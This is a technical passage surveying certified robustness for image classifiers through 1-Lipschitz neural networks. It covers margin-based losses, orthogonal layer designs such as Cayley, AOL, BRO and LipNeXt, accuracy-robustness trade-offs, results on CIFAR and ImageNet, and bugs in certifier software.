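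Brau and colleagues compare two networks around a single CIFAR-10 image. ResNet-56, an ordinary residual network, has a margin of 10.2 that falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, an average slope of roughly 146. The other network is 1-Lipschitz and has a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of 0.24 × √2 ≈ 0.34. The 1-Lipschitz network's margin is 30 times smaller, but its label is provably stable over more than three times the distance at which ResNet-56's label changes.

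An ℓ2 radius of 0.24 corresponds to a much smaller radius in the ℓ∞ norm. Changing all 3,072 values by $a$ gives an ℓ2 length of about $55.4a$, so the certificate covers only $a \le 0.24/55.4 \approx 0.0043$, or about 1.1/255, compared with the usual limit of 8/255. But it also guarantees that changing any single value by up to 61 brightness steps won't alter the prediction.

### Losses that enlarge margins

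An unconstrained network can lower cross-entropy just by scaling up its scores, so minimizing this loss does little to improve the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant $L$. Béthune and colleagues prove that driving the loss to zero on an unconstrained network sends $L$ to infinity. Fixing $L$ rules out lowering the loss by scaling alone, but the training objective must still favor large margins.

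*Lipschitz-margin training*, the method of Tsuzuku and colleagues, sets a target radius $c$ and, during training, adds $\sqrt2\,cL$ to every score except the correct one before computing the usual loss. To classify an image correctly, the network must now score the correct class $\sqrt2\,cL$ above every other class, which is exactly the condition for a certified radius of $c$. The method re-estimates $L$ at every step, which takes about as much computation as adding one image to each batch. Tsuzuku and colleagues warn that if $c$ is extremely large, the best solution is a constant function, which is perfectly stable but useless.

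On a small network for 28 × 28 images, this raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. They then trained a 16-layer wide residual network on SVHN and compared it with Parseval training and other regularisers. Carlini and Wagner's attack ran for 100 iterations from a single starting point. The table gives accuracy in percent for four ℓ2 perturbation sizes.

| Perturbation size | Lipschitz-margin training | Parseval | Weight decay | Penalty on spectral norms |
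|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean images) | 96.38 | 98.30 | 98.31 | 98.27 |
| 0.2 | 86.90 | 71.35 | 72.38 | 73.66 |
| 0.5 | 55.11 | 17.92 | 20.98 | 20.35 |
| 1.0 | 17.69 | 0.94 | 2.02 | 1.39 |

Against this iterated attack, the Parseval network was slightly less robust than the one with plain weight decay. Tsuzuku and colleagues say their own method did better because it enlarges the margins and because its estimate of $L$ includes batch normalisation, which cancels the limits on the weights in the other networks. The comparison doesn't separate the two effects. The median certified radius on SVHN was still only about 0.029, far below the distances at which the attack began to succeed on most images.

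The *hinge loss* states the same goal more directly:

$$\max\big(0,\; \sqrt2\,L\varepsilon - M\big).$$

Here $M$ is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. Once an image has a certified radius of ε, its loss is zero and it no longer influences training.

According to Brau and colleagues, a smoother alternative is cross-entropy with an offset $m$ and a temperature $t$. It subtracts $m$ from the correct class's score, divides all the scores by $t$, and multiplies the resulting loss by $t$. With two classes this gives

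$$t \log\!\big(1 + e^{(m - M)/t}\big).$$

Subtracting $m$ from the correct score has the same effect as adding it to all the others, so Lipschitz-margin training is the case $t = 1$, $m = \sqrt2\,cL$. As $t$ approaches zero, the formula becomes the hinge loss.

The temperature $t$ controls how strongly the loss pushes up each image's margin. Suppose $L = 1$ and the target radius is 0.5, so that $m \approx 0.71$. An image with a margin of 0.34 misses the target, and one with a margin of 1 exceeds it. At $t = 0.1$, the loss pushes their margins up with strengths of 0.98 and 0.05, respectively. At $t = 1$, the strengths are 0.59 and 0.43, so training keeps widening margins that already meet the target. This fits the pattern Brau and colleagues report, in which a higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

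Later losses adjust the same quantities. GloRo adds an extra class whose score is that of the highest-scoring competing class plus $\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon$. If the extra class has the highest score, the image has no certificate at ε. EMMA adapts the offset to the competing class that is currently closest, and logit annealing reduces the loss's effect on images whose margins are already large.

### Global and local constants

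A global Lipschitz constant reflects the steepest place anywhere in the input space, even if no image lies near it. Lassance and colleagues give an extreme example. Two training points, 0 and 1, belong to different classes, and the score jumps from one value to another halfway between them. No classifier could be more robust at those two points, but the score has no finite Lipschitz constant. A small constant relative to the margin is therefore sufficient for robustness but not necessary. (In this example, the score $x - 0.5$ gives the same labels with a constant of 1.)

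Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, derive a separate bound for each image. If the gap between the scores of classes $y$ and $j$ changes at a rate of at most $s$ within a distance $R$ of the image, then class $j$ can't overtake class $y$ within a distance of $R$ or the gap at the image divided by $s$, whichever is smaller. They also propose a matching penalty on the gradients of these gaps, called Cross-Lipschitz regularisation. Finding $s$ requires bounding the rate of change over the whole region, which is hard for a deep network, and their guarantee for neural networks covers only those with one hidden layer.

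Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated where the certificate is loose, which suggests how much a local constant would improve it. Their estimates use the largest gradients they could find and the perturbations found by DeepFool, and are expressed as factors, with 1 meaning no loss.

| Step at which the radius shrinks | Ordinary network | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|
| From the true global constant to the computed bound | 39.9 | 1.42 |
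| From the local constant to the global one | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| From the shortest perturbation found to the local bound | 1.82 | 1.15 |

In the ordinary network, nearly all the loss came from the computed bound, and replacing the global constant with a local one would have gained only 13%. Training against the bound removed most of the slack. These results come from one small network and are estimates, because a search for steep gradients can miss the steepest one. A later paper, *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023), introduces a bound provably tighter than the product over layers but still lists its reliance on global constants as a limitation.

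### The absolute value problem

Keeping the computed bound small also restricts what a network can represent. In *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) show this with the absolute value $|x|$, which is 1-Lipschitz. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first weight matrix is the column $(1, -1)$ and the second is the row $(1, 1)$. Each has a spectral norm of √2, so the computed bound is their product, 2, and the certified radius is half what the true constant of 1 would give.

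No other choice of weights avoids this. For the ℓ∞ norm, Huster and colleagues follow the network's output along a line and add up the sizes of all the changes in its slope, plus the size of the slope at each end. They prove that this total is at most $2k$ for a ReLU network whose layer norms multiply to $k$. For $|x|$, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end, so the total is 4 and $k$ must be at least 2. A zigzag with slopes of ±1 and ten turns has a total of 22, so it needs $k \ge 11$, although its true Lipschitz constant is still 1.

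Huster and colleagues extend the result to ℓ2 using an inequality between the two matrix norms that doesn't hold in general. For example, the column $(1, 1)$ has an ℓ∞ norm of 1 but a spectral norm of √2. Anil and colleagues prove the ℓ2 case differently. Suppose every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1 and the activation function is ReLU or any other non-decreasing 1-Lipschitz function applied to each unit separately. If the slope of the output is 1 almost everywhere, the function must be linear. With ReLU, this is because an inactive unit blocks its part of the gradient, and no later layer can enlarge what remains. The slope therefore stays at 1 only if all the units that affect the output are active, and a ReLU network with all its units active is linear. In training, Anil and colleagues found that tightly constrained ReLU networks kept most of their units active and lost much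 of their ability to represent nonlinear functions.

Huster and colleagues also penalised the product of the norms in an MNIST network with 500 hidden units. Strengthening the penalty enlarged the certified radius at first, but after a point it only reduced accuracy. The same happened on the training images, and adding layers helped little, so the researchers concluded that the networks were underfitting.

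### Sorting and residual layers

Anil and colleagues replace ReLU with *GroupSort*, which divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only reorders numbers, so it never shortens a gradient. With groups of two, a network can compute the absolute value exactly. The first layer turns $x$ into $(x, -x)/\sqrt2$, sorting gives $(|x|, -|x|)/\sqrt2$, and an output layer with weights $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$ returns $|x|$. Both weight matrices have a spectral norm of 1, so the product of their norms equals the Lipschitz constant of $|x|$.

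They also prove that GroupSort networks with suitably limited weights can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. The proof uses a variant of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result on approximation. The variant applies to a family of 1-Lipschitz functions on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and it has two conditions. First, the family must contain the maximum and minimum of any two of its members, which GroupSort networks can compute by sorting. Second, for any two inputs and any pair of values that a 1-Lipschitz function could take there, some member of the family must take those values. A family that meets both conditions can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on that set as closely as desired.

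The theorem does not quite cover the networks people train. Béthune and colleagues state it for Euclidean distances between inputs, and their version limits the length of each row in the first matrix and the ℓ∞ norm of every later matrix. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) also uses a mixed norm of this kind. Researchers mostly use orthogonal matrices instead, and Brau and colleagues caution that the result doesn't transfer directly to the ℓ2 setting of the certificate.

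ReLU itself turns out not to be the obstacle. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study residual layers of the form

$$x \;\mapsto\; x - \tau\, W^\top \text{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad 0 \le \tau \le \frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}.$$

The minus sign and the repeated $W$ keep this layer 1-Lipschitz without the averaging that Parseval networks need. The layer's Jacobian is $I - \tau W^\top D W$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with 1 for active units and 0 for inactive ones. This Jacobian is symmetric with eigenvalues between −1 and 1, so the layer never moves two inputs farther apart. With $\tau = 2$, $b = 0$ and the single row $W = (-1, 1)/\sqrt2$, the layer sorts $(x_1, x_2)$ into their maximum and minimum.

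Murari and colleagues prove that networks of these layers can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output, given enough width and depth. However, the theorem leaves the first linear map unconstrained and covers only the networks that turn out to be 1-Lipschitz. Published networks of this type limit the norm of that map to 1, so the theorem doesn't show that they can approximate every such function.

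A second theorem fixes this by placing explicit limits on all the weights. It applies to a new architecture that has extra linear maps between the residual layers and a width of only the number of inputs plus three, or 3,075 for CIFAR-10. The construction carries a copy of the input through the network and adds one linear piece of the target function at a time, so a complicated function may need a very deep network. The paper contains no experiments.

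Both theorems apply to networks with a single output, but a ten-class classifier has ten. For several outputs, Murari and colleagues prove that suitable approximations exist, but not that the networks themselves are 1-Lipschitz. Ten separate one-output networks would avoid this problem, but the gap between two scores could then change at a rate of up to 2 instead of √2, which would make the certified radius about 29% smaller for the same margin.

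### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Even a network that can represent every 1-Lipschitz function might have to give up accuracy to be robust. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove that this trade-off occurs in a simple setting, and argue that robust classifiers learn fundamentally different features from those of standard classifiers.

A small example shows how accuracy and robustness can conflict. Suppose one feature gives the right label 95% of the time and is too large for an attacker to alter. Another 10,000 features each average +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with independent random variation of standard deviation 1. Averaging these weak features reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, so the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can make each class's weak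 features look exactly like the other's, which reduces the accuracy of the average to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced TRADES, splits the error under attack into the ordinary error rate and the boundary error. The boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to succeed. Reducing one part need not conflict with reducing the other, because both could be zero if the classes were far enough apart.

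*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that image classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. If inputs from different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can score each class by the distance from the input $x$ to the nearest member of that class, divided by $r$, and choose the class with the lowest score. At any input from the data, the correct class scores 0 and every other class scores at least 2. Moving the input by less than $r$ changes each score by less than 1, so the correct class still has the lowest score.

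Huster and colleagues found that for 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the nearest image of another class is at least 4.58 away in ℓ2 and 0.392 in ℓ∞. Half of those distances is 2.29 and about 50/255, far above the usual perturbation limits of 0.5 and 8/255, which suggests there is room for a classifier to be robust at those limits. However, the distances are between images in the dataset, and images outside it may lie closer together. The classifier built from the dataset's images also compares a new image with stored examples, and Huster and colleagues expect such a function to generalise poorly.

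Béthune and colleagues argue that the Lipschitz constraint does not itself reduce accuracy. For practically any division of the inputs into two classes, some 1-Lipschitz function has exactly that decision boundary. One such function is the signed distance to the boundary, which is positive on one side and negative on the other, and its certificates equal the true distances. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks to reproduce an almost fractal boundary and to fit random labels on CIFAR-100 with 99.96% accuracy.

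Reproducing a decision boundary doesn't move it away from the data, and fitting random labels doesn't show that a network is robust. The rescaling argument also doesn't resolve the objection from Huster and colleagues, because it requires dividing by the true Lipschitz constant, which is usually unknown. Dividing by a computed bound like AlexNet's 790,000 would turn a margin of 10 into about 0.00001, so the certificate would still be useless.

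In their account, the loss determines the balance between accuracy and robustness. A low temperature favours accuracy. A very high one maximises the average certificate, where certificates for misclassified inputs count as negative. They prove that the resulting classifier can be wrong almost half the time even when the classes don't overlap. With a well-chosen loss, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but as they varied the settings, higher robust accuracy still came with lower clean accuracy.

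They also prove that 1-Lipschitz classifiers that abstain when the score is below a margin $m$ are learnable from a finite number of examples. For images, that number is impractically large. The bound on the capacity of these classifiers grows as $(1/m)^n$, where $n$ is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 with $m = 0.5$, this factor is $2^{3072}$.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) attributes the difficulty to this gap between fitting the training images and generalising to new ones, and stresses the amount of training data. Brau and colleagues report that in its CIFAR-10 experiments, each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points of certified accuracy. At that rate, gaining 20 points would take 16 times as much data.

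## Layers that are 1-Lipschitz by construction

The Parseval update only brings weight matrices close to having orthonormal rows, but a certificate requires a bound that holds exactly. Later researchers therefore built the bound into the layers. Some divide each matrix by its spectral norm. Others compute the matrix from unconstrained parameters, using a formula that guarantees a spectral norm of at most 1. The newest approach starts from orthogonal matrices and only rotates them.

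### Dividing by the spectral norm

Miyato and colleagues introduced this division, called *spectral normalisation*, in 2018 for generative adversarial networks, in which an image generator is trained against a classifier that learns to distinguish its images from real ones.

Dividing the toy matrix with rows $(3, 0)$ and $(4, 5)$ by its largest singular value changes its singular values from 6.71 and 2.24 to 1 and 1/3. The layer can no longer enlarge differences between inputs, but it shrinks differences along one direction to a third of their size. Five such layers in a row could shrink them by a factor of 243. A network can't build the large margins it needs from differences that earlier layers have removed. Most later designs therefore aim for matrices whose singular values are all 1.

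### Computing an orthogonal matrix from free parameters

In a *parameterised* layer, training adjusts an unconstrained matrix $\theta$, and the layer uses a matrix computed from it. Gradient descent works as usual because backpropagation passes through that computation.

Trockman and Kolter used the *Cayley transform* for this in 2021. With the toy matrix as $\theta$, the first step subtracts the transpose:

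$$A = \theta - \theta^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -4 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix is *skew-symmetric*, meaning that it equals minus its own transpose. The second step is

$$W = (I - A)(I + A)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 \\ -4 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \cdot \frac{1}{17}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 \\ -4 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{17}\begin{pmatrix} -15 & 8 \\ -8 & -15 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both rows have length 1, since 15² + 8² = 17², and they are perpendicular. $W$ is a clockwise rotation by about 152°. The same construction works for matrices of any size. For a skew-symmetric $A$, the vector $Ax$ is always perpendicular to $x$, so $(I + A)x$ and $(I - A)x$ have the same length. Applying $(I + A)^{-1}$ and then $I - A$ therefore preserves length.

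An entry larger than 4 would bring the rotation closer to 180°, but no finite entry reaches it. Luo and colleagues note that the Cayley transform can't produce an orthogonal matrix with −1 as an eigenvalue, which excludes reflections as well as half-turns.

Other formulas give different results for the same $\theta$:

| Method | Formula | Rows of the result | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | $\theta / \lVert\theta\rVert_2$ | (0.45, 0), (0.60, 0.75) | 1, 0.33 |
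| AOL | $\theta D^{-1/2}$ | (0.45, 0), (0.60, 0.75) | 1, 0.33 |
| Cayley | $(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}$ | (−0.88, 0.47), (−0.47, −0.88) | 1, 1 |
| SOC | $\exp(A)$ | (−0.65, 0.76), (−0.76, −0.65) | 1, 1 |
| LOT | $\theta(\theta^\top\theta)^{-1/2}$ | (0.89, −0.45), (0.45, 0.89) | 1, 1 |
| Cholesky | $\theta L^{-\top}$, with $\theta^\top\theta = LL^\top$ | (0.6, −0.8), (0.8, 0.6) | 1, 1 |
| BRO, first column only | $I - 2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$ | (0.28, −0.96), (−0.96, −0.28) | 1, 1 |

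The differences between the results are harmless in themselves, because training adjusts $\theta$ to make the result useful. The methods differ more importantly in how exactly a computer can evaluate them and how much computation this takes.

*Skew orthogonal convolution* (SOC) uses the matrix exponential, $I + A + A^2/2 + A^3/6 + \dots$, which turns this $A$ into a rotation by 4 radians. A program has to truncate the series. For a rotation by 1 radian, stopping at $A^2/2$ gives a matrix with a spectral norm of 1.118, and stopping at $A^5/120$ gives 1.0009. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* that SOC layers can therefore fail to be 1-Lipschitz. They also tested LOT, which finds the closest orthogonal matrix to $\theta$ with an iterative method for the matrix square root. LOT lost orthogonality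 when $\theta$ was badly conditioned, even in 64-bit arithmetic, and a standard random initialisation was enough to cause this.

Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, settle for less than orthogonality. Their layer, AOL, rescales each column of $\theta$. For the toy matrix,

$$\theta^\top\theta = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 20 \\ 20 & 25 \end{pmatrix},$$

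and the absolute values in each row add up to 45. $D$ is the diagonal matrix of these sums, so AOL divides both columns by √45 ≈ 6.71. That happens to equal the spectral norm here. For other matrices AOL can shrink more than necessary, but the bound holds without any iteration. If the columns of $\theta$ are perpendicular, the off-diagonal entries vanish and AOL returns an orthogonal matrix. Training seems to exploit this, because Prach and Lampert report that the learned matrices end up close to orthogonal.

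*A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) set out to bring these constructions into one framework, and introduced SDP-based Lipschitz layers (SLL). The name refers to semidefinite programming, a type of optimisation over matrices. In the form that Brau and colleagues give, an SLL layer computes

$$x - 2\,\theta D^{-1}\,\text{ReLU}(\theta^\top x + b).$$

SLL resembles the residual layers for which Murari and colleagues proved their approximation theorem. Those layers divide by the squared spectral norm, while SLL divides by AOL's row sums and needs no estimate of the norm.

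Lai and colleagues' own layer, the *block reflector* (BRO), reverses every direction spanned by the columns of $V$ and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged. $V$ must have fewer columns than rows, because a square $V$ of full rank would give $-I$ whatever its entries were. Having fewer columns also saves parameters and computation. A single BRO layer can produce only these reflections, so the network has to combine many layers to get other orthogonal maps.

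### Why convolutions are harder

For a fully connected layer, a program can compute the matrix once after training and store it. A convolution has few parameters but acts as a huge matrix. With 64 channels on a 32 × 32 image, it maps 65,536 numbers to 65,536 numbers, so its matrix has 4.3 billion entries.

Making a convolution's small kernel orthonormal doesn't guarantee that the layer is 1-Lipschitz. For example, the kernel $(0.6, 0.8)$ has length 1, but on a one-dimensional signal with one channel, it multiplies a constant signal by 1.4 and shrinks a signal that alternates between 1 and −1 to 0.2 times its size.

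Those two factors are values of the kernel's frequency response, and the *Fourier transform* gives the response at every frequency in between. The transform rewrites a signal as a sum of waves and, suitably scaled, preserves length. If the convolution wraps around at the image's edges, it acts on each frequency separately. The layer with 64 channels then splits into 1,024 complex 64 × 64 matrices, with about 4.2 million entries in total. The convolution is 1-Lipschitz exactly when each matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1, so one can apply the Cayley transform or a block reflector to each matrix.

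The wrap-around mixes opposite edges of the image. To avoid this, Lai and colleagues pad the image with zeros and crop the output, which slightly reduces its norm. The larger problem is that the corrected kernels are as big as the image, so it takes less computation to stay in the frequency domain. Each layer then needs complex-number arithmetic, plus a Fourier transform and its inverse on every pass, even after training. SOC works directly on the image but applies several convolutions per layer, and its original version doesn't allow the result to be stored in advance.

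Memory often limits what researchers can train. Using the same architecture, Lai and colleagues could fit 12 BRO or SOC layers, but only six Cayley layers or two LOT layers. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) systematically compares memory, speed and certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues refer to it in their tutorial but decline to name a best layer, because the choice depends on the hardware, the architecture and the target radius.

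Software has since cut the extra time. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) presents a library whose default orthogonal convolution constructs an ordinary kernel and needs no Fourier transform. On ImageNet, with batches of 256 images, it takes at most 1.13 times as long as an unconstrained convolution. The library's version of SOC also computes its kernel once per weight update, so the extra time no longer grows with the batch size.

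### Rotating the weights during training

All these formulas run inside the network, and training has to differentiate through them at every step. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, instead store an orthogonal matrix $X$ and change how the optimiser updates it. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $X$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a basic version of the update is

$$X \leftarrow X \exp(-\eta A), \qquad A = \tfrac12\big(X^\top G - G^\top X\big).$$

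$A$ is skew-symmetric, so its exponential is a rotation, and an orthogonal matrix times a rotation is still orthogonal. The orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all matrices, and this update moves along it.

An ordinary step in the same direction would leave the surface of orthogonal matrices. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an $A$ whose nonzero entries are ±1, subtracting $0.1A$ from the 2 × 2 identity gives a matrix whose singular values are both 1.005. Multiplying a thousand such matrices together would give singular values of about 145. The exponential gives a pure rotation by 0.1 radians every time.

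Computing exponentials exactly would be slow, but each update is small, so Hu and colleagues stop the series after the squared term when the Frobenius norm of the exponent is below 0.05. The resulting singular values are then off by at most about two parts in ten million, compared with 12% for the rotation by 1 radian. Larger exponents get more terms. Once per pass through the data, the program replaces each matrix with the closest orthogonal one, which removes the accumulated error. Without this reset, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 72/255 fell from 58.8% to 57.2%.

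No comparable update is known for convolution kernels, so LipNeXt has no convolutions. Each block multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of them by one pixel (a sixteenth in each of four directions) and multiplies by that matrix's transpose. Shifting only rearranges values, so it preserves length. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 85.0% with this design, 62.2% without any shift and 79.0% with every channel shifted.

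Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around preserves all lengths only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, 1 or −1. The printed proof has a gap, since the kernel $(1, 1, 1, -1)/2$ also preserves every length on a circular signal of four values. The conclusion holds for kernels no wider than half the image, which covers the usual 3 × 3 filters.

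### Logit annealing

An orthogonal network still needs a loss that produces useful margins. One earlier method subtracts a multiple of the margin from cross-entropy, so larger margins always lower the loss. Lai and colleagues object that a 1-Lipschitz network has too little capacity to enlarge every margin at once, and they support this with a lower bound on the average margin loss that rises as capacity falls. Béthune and colleagues' success in fitting random labels is compatible with this, since a network can predict a label correctly with a tiny margin.

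Their *logit annealing* loss multiplies the offset cross-entropy by an extra factor:

$$-T\,(1 - p_y)^{\beta} \log p_y, \qquad p = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z - \xi e_y}{T}\right).$$

Here $z$ is the vector of scores, $e_y$ has a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere, $T$ is the temperature and $\xi$ is the offset. With $\beta = 1$, the loss is reduced to half for an image with $p_y = 0.5$ and to a twentieth for one with $p_y = 0.95$, so images with large margins have little influence on training.

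On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.284 with this loss, 0.275 with the margin term and 0.258 with plain cross-entropy. Lai and colleagues' network, BRONet, combines BRO layers with logit annealing and also changes the pooling in an earlier architecture, LiResNet. On ImageNet, the new loss contributed more than the BRO layers. It raised certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%, the pooling added another 0.5 points, and the BRO layers added 0.5 more.

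### Certified accuracy since 2021

The usual ℓ2 radii in this literature are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. The smallest lets an attacker change one value by 36 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by about 0.65 steps each. The table gives the accuracies, in percent, that Lai and colleagues and Hu and colleagues compiled for networks trained without generated images.

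| Year | Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10: clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | CIFAR-100: clean | 36/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Cayley | 21M | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 | 43.3 | 29.2 | 11.0 |
| 2021 | CPL | 236M | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 | 47.8 | 33.4 | 12.6 |
| 2022 | SOC, improved | 27M | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 | 47.8 | 34.8 | 15.8 |
| 2022 | LOT | 18M | 77.1 | 64.3 | 49.5 | 36.3 | 48.8 | 35.2 | 16.2 |
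| 2022 | AOL | 136M | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 | 43.7 | 33.7 | 20.7 |
| 2023 | SLL | 236M | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 | 47.8 | 36.7 | 22.2 |
| 2024 | LiResNet | 83M | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 | 53.0 | 40.2 | 19.2 |
| 2025 | BRONet | 68M | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 | 54.3 | 40.2 | 20.3 |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 64M | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 | 53.3 | 41.3 | 21.8 |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 256M | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 | 57.4 | 44.1 | 22.2 |

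CPL is the residual layer that divides by the squared spectral norm. LiResNet estimates the norms of its convolutions with the power method and limits them through the loss.

At a radius of 36/255, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by about 12 points in five years. At 108/255, AOL from 2022 still leads with 49.0%, followed by SLL, though both sacrifice clean accuracy to achieve this. Prach and Lampert trained AOL with a loss whose temperature can be set to favour large radii, so AOL's lead may come more from the loss than from the layer.

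The rows also come from papers with different architectures and training schedules. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced CPL, retrained the Cayley and SOC networks for its comparison but could not use the same architecture for all of them.

Lai and colleagues came closer to a fair test by changing only the convolutional layers in LiResNet and using logit annealing and generated training images in every run. At 36/255 on CIFAR-10, the seven options ranged from 76.4% for LOT to 78.3% for BRO. LiResNet's original layers reached 78.1%, and Cayley reached 77.7% with half as many layers as BRO. Cayley's published result in 2021 was 61.4%, so most of the improvement since then must have come from the architecture, the loss and the data.

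ImageNet was long the weak point of these methods. The next table gives results at 36/255.

| Year | Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | LiResNet | 51M | none | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| 2024 | LiResNet++ | 83M | yes | 49.0 | 38.3 |
| 2025 | BRONet | 86M | none | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| 2025 | BRONet | 86M | 2 million | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 1B | none | 55.9 | 40.3 |
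| 2026 | LipNeXt | 2B | none | 57.0 | 41.2 |

Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt improves on earlier work by three percentage points, which holds against BRONet trained without generated images. LipNeXt beats the BRONet trained with generated images by half a point, using a network 23 times as large.

LipNeXt's advantage is clearer at a radius of 1. A 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt trained separately for that radius certified 22.4% of images, compared with 14.2% for the 51-million-parameter LiResNet. Even this radius is small for a large picture, because a perturbation of that size spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image changes each value by about two-thirds of a brightness step.

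LipNeXt is also fast for its size. On a machine with eight H100 processors, LipNeXt took 8.9 minutes for one pass through ImageNet with 1 billion parameters and 17.8 minutes with 2 billion. BRONet took 10.5 minutes with 86 million. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to BRONet's use of complex-number arithmetic, which can't use fast low-precision number formats.

### The value of generated images

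According to *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2024), training for certified robustness requires more capacity and data than ordinary training, and the best Lipschitz networks of the time tended to underfit. The extra training images come from diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. The table shows how these images affect BRONet, in percent.

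| Dataset | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| | 4 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | none | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| | 1 million | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
| ImageNet | none | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| | 2 million | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |

The 12-point gain at 108/255 on CIFAR-10 is larger than any difference between layers in the controlled comparison, but it required 80 generated images for every original. The rate that Brau and colleagues report for CIFAR-10, five points per doubling of the training set, evidently doesn't apply here, since it would have produced a gain of more than 30 points.

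LipNeXt gains from generated images for a different reason. Its larger versions overfit on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy rising while certified accuracy falls. With generated images, a version with 512 million parameters reached 92.7% clean accuracy and certified accuracies of 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% at the three radii. The last figure is 1.3 points above BRONet's, but LipNeXt has over seven times as many parameters. It is well below the 76% average accuracy of ℓ2 models on RobustBench under attacks of radius 0.5, although attacks overestimate robustness and certificates underestimate it.

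### Certificates that fail in software

A program can issue incorrect certificates even when the theorem behind it holds for exact numbers. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes exploitable flaws, and Brau and colleagues say that some of them are in the reference implementation of GloRo.

The power method, whose estimates approach the spectral norm from below, is a weak point in many such programs. For the toy matrix and the starting vector $(1, 0)$, the first estimate is 5 and the second is 6.67, while the true value is 6.71. A program that stopped at the first estimate would produce a "normalised" matrix that still stretches some vectors by a factor of 1.34. Even the second estimate is 0.5% too low, and the same error in 28 layers would make certified radii about 16% too large. With the starting vector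 $(1, -1)$, the method would return 2.24 at every iteration in exact arithmetic.

*Gram iteration* avoids this by approaching the norm from above. For the same matrix, its estimates are 7.07, 6.73 and 6.7083, all above the true 6.7082. AOL doesn't estimate the norm, because it computes its bound from simple sums. Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language with tools that check a proof that the code meets its specification.

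Mistakes in the layers matter just as much. When Boissin and colleagues tested published code for their library, they found that the HouseHolder activation function lacked a factor of 1/√2. It was therefore √2-Lipschitz, and ten of them in a row could stretch a difference by a factor of 32. Batch normalisation caused a similar problem in earlier networks, so the library replaces it with layers that subtract the mean but don't change the variance.

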